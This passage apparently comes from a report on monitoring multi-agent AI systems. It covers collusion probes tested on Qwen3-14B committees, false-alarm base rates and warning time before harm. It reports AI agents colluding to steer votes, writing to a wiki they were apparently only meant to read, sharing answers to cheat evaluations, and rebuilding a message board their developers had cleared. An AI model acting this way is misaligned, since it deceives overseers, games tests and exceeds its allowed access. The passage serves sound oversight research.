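Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity with a probe, which is a small classifier. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested probes on simulated committees of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents, which discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. Some agents received a secret instruction to steer the committee towards the worse-supported option. Others received the same instruction but refused, and others coordinated privately for an honest reason.

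A detector rebuilt from a published design flagged 88% of the colluding agents. It also flagged 85% of the agents that refused to collude and 76% of the honest coordinators, so it was mostly detecting that an agent had received a special instruction. Such a detector could easily miss an unintended collective strategy, which involves no special instruction. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* likewise found that probes trained on instructed collusion transferred only partly to emergent collusion.

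Timing can also make a detector look better than it is. A rule that checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option identified successful collusion almost perfectly, but only after the vote. Reading the discussion before the vote did not help much, because in 57% of attempts no colluder had yet argued publicly for the option.

Mohsin and Rahman also trained a probe on agents that all received the same instruction and could decide whether to follow it. This probe comes closer to detecting the decision to collude. Before the vote, it caught 45% of attempts, with false alarms in 1% of the other committees.

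### Why someone has to judge the alarms

Even that false-alarm rate is a problem if unwanted strategies are rare. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 groups and 100 of them develop an unwanted strategy. A detector with these rates would raise 45 correct alarms and 99 false ones. If only ten groups developed such a strategy, four or five alarms would be correct and about 100 would be false.

When agents adopt a correct bug fix from a shared page, diversity falls, the traceable share rises and lineages become more concentrated. Cheating that spreads from a page produces the same changes, so these measures can detect convergence but not whether it is harmful.

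A reviewer therefore has to examine the practices that spread and judge whether the developers would still want the results if they knew how the agents had obtained them. Copying makes this easier in one respect, because the reviewer can check a few examples of a widespread practice instead of every run.

A language model could do some of this work if it were told what the test was meant to measure. Anderson advises using a different model from the one the agents run on, ideally from another family, because copies of the same model may fail in the same way at the same time.

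### How much warning past cases allowed

On the wiki, 23 days passed between the first successful edit and the start of large-scale answer-sharing. That was enough time to intervene, but only for someone watching the wiki or the agents' outgoing traffic. A single successful edit was enough to show such an observer that agents could write to a site they were apparently only meant to read. Measures of spread would have revealed the activity much later. Of the 1,201 usernames that De Marzo and colleagues studied, 505 first appeared on 16 June, the day large-scale sharing began.

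The attack on Hugging Face shows that a delay helps little if nobody is watching. Anderson reports that OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring systems during the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI also cleared the agents' original message board without detecting it, and the agents eventually rebuilt it. An observer who saw the board return could have inferred that clearing it would not stop the agents from exchanging messages.

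When agents choose in sequence, a monitor can get useful warning from the early choices. In the song experiment, it could have forecast the most popular songs from the first 30 of a world's 720 agents, or about 4% of the choices.

Coordination that comes from a shared prior, such as the Gemini sellers' identical opening prices, gives no such interval because it is present from the first move. Anderson warns of a similar risk when many agents work in one environment, such as a company's code repository, and something in that environment makes them misbehave together.

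A developer can gain some time by starting a few agents and examining what they do before releasing the rest. This could reveal a harmful default or a problem in the environment, but it may miss practices that appear only in larger groups.
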